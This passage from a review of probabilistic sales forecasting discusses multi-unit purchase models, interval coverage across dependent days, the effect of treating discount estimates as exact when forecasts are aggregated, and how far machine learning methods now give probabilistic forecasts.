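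Berry, Helman and West (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, tried to explain the spikes instead of adding noise. Their model forecasts how many customers will buy an item, then how many units each will take. It estimates the chance that a buyer takes more than one unit, the chance that such a buyer takes more than two, and so on up to four. If these chances were 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the chance of a buyer taking five or more would be their product, about 1%. Large purchases are rare, but the data contain enough purchases to estimate each step. Large purchases still matter in a busy store. For their best-selling product, with 23 buyers a day and a 1.1% chance each, at least one buyer takes five or more on about 22% of days.

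The test covered three spaghetti products in one store for most of a year. The 65% intervals for one-day-ahead forecasts contained about 60% of outcomes for the best-selling product and about 71% for the slowest-selling one. These results are fairly good, but three products are too few to show how the method would perform across a supermarket.

Two of their forecasts show why the dependence between days matters. The table shows how many of the next 14 days had sales inside the interval.

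| Forecast date | Product | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2017 | Best-seller | 7 | 14 |
| | Second | 11 | 14 |
| | Slowest | 8 | 14 |
| 25 April 2017 | Best-seller | 2 | 13 |
| | Second | 4 | 13 |
| | Slowest | 5 | 14 |

If the days were independent, an accurate 50% interval would contain 2 or fewer of 14 outcomes less than 1% of the time. In April the forecasts were somewhat too high throughout the fortnight, so the misses occurred together. A forecaster who judged the model on either date alone would have reached the wrong conclusion.

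### The plug-in shortcut

To save computing time, the grocery study treated its estimates of the chain-wide discount effects as exact, so its forecasts leave out the uncertainty in those estimates. Yanchenko and colleagues judge that this omission has "modest practical impact". When they added net price, they also used the median price forecast instead of the full range of possible prices.

For a single store group, a rough calculation suggests that ignoring uncertainty about a discount's effect has little influence on the forecast interval's coverage. Suppose that, across the chain, each percentage point of items with a price cut adds 0.004 to log revenue, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and that a group plans to cut prices on 20% of its items. The discount then adds 0.08 to log revenue, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If everything else contributes a standard deviation of 0.10, the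 total standard deviation is 0.102, and a 90% interval that ignores the discount's uncertainty has 89% coverage.

The shortcut matters more when the groups are added together. Suppose all nine groups are the same size, run the same promotion, and have otherwise independent errors. Those errors largely cancel in the total, so their standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.033, but the error in the discount effect is common to all nine groups and stays at 0.02. The 90% interval for the chain's total then contains the actual total only 84% of the time. Coverage for a single group also drops to 84% if 60% of its items are on a price cut. Intervals would therefore be least reliable for large promotions and chain-wide plans, where managers have the most money at stake.

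The paper could have settled the matter by reporting coverage. It plots 90% intervals for several categories, but its comparisons in the main text use MAPE, which measures only the accuracy of point forecasts. Bernaciak, Griffin and Manolopoulou raised the question of full uncertainty in their commentary, and Yanchenko and colleagues replied that testing the shortcut across different measures and decisions "could indeed be useful". A straightforward fix would be to repeat the store-group forecasts with many random draws of the discount effect, as Berry and West did with the shared day-of-week effect. Each draw would have to be the same for all nine groups to get the chain's total right.

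### How far "typically" still holds

The statement that learning algorithms are typically not probabilistic was fair in 2021 for standard random forests, SVR and networks trained on squared error, but it was already out of date about what the algorithms could do. Ant Financial's boosted trees and the M5 uncertainty competition both dated from 2020, and the Duke group had already acknowledged in its own household study that deep learning could produce probabilistic forecasts.

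Today the description fits common practice better than it fits the methods. A forecaster can get quantiles from boosted trees by changing the loss function, or from a pretrained model without training it further. Yet most of the recent comparisons on retail, company and tax revenue rank algorithms by point errors such as RMSE and MAPE. Iyer and Dabbeeru still added ranges to their point forecasts after producing them.

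Bayesian dynamic models still have a practical advantage in forecasting totals over time. Updating a DLM along simulated paths gives the distribution for a week, a quarter or a year from a single model. Boosted trees that forecast each week's quantiles separately would need an additional model of how the weeks move together. Machine learning methods can share this advantage if they simulate the future step by step, as networks like DeepAR do, instead of forecasting each date separately.
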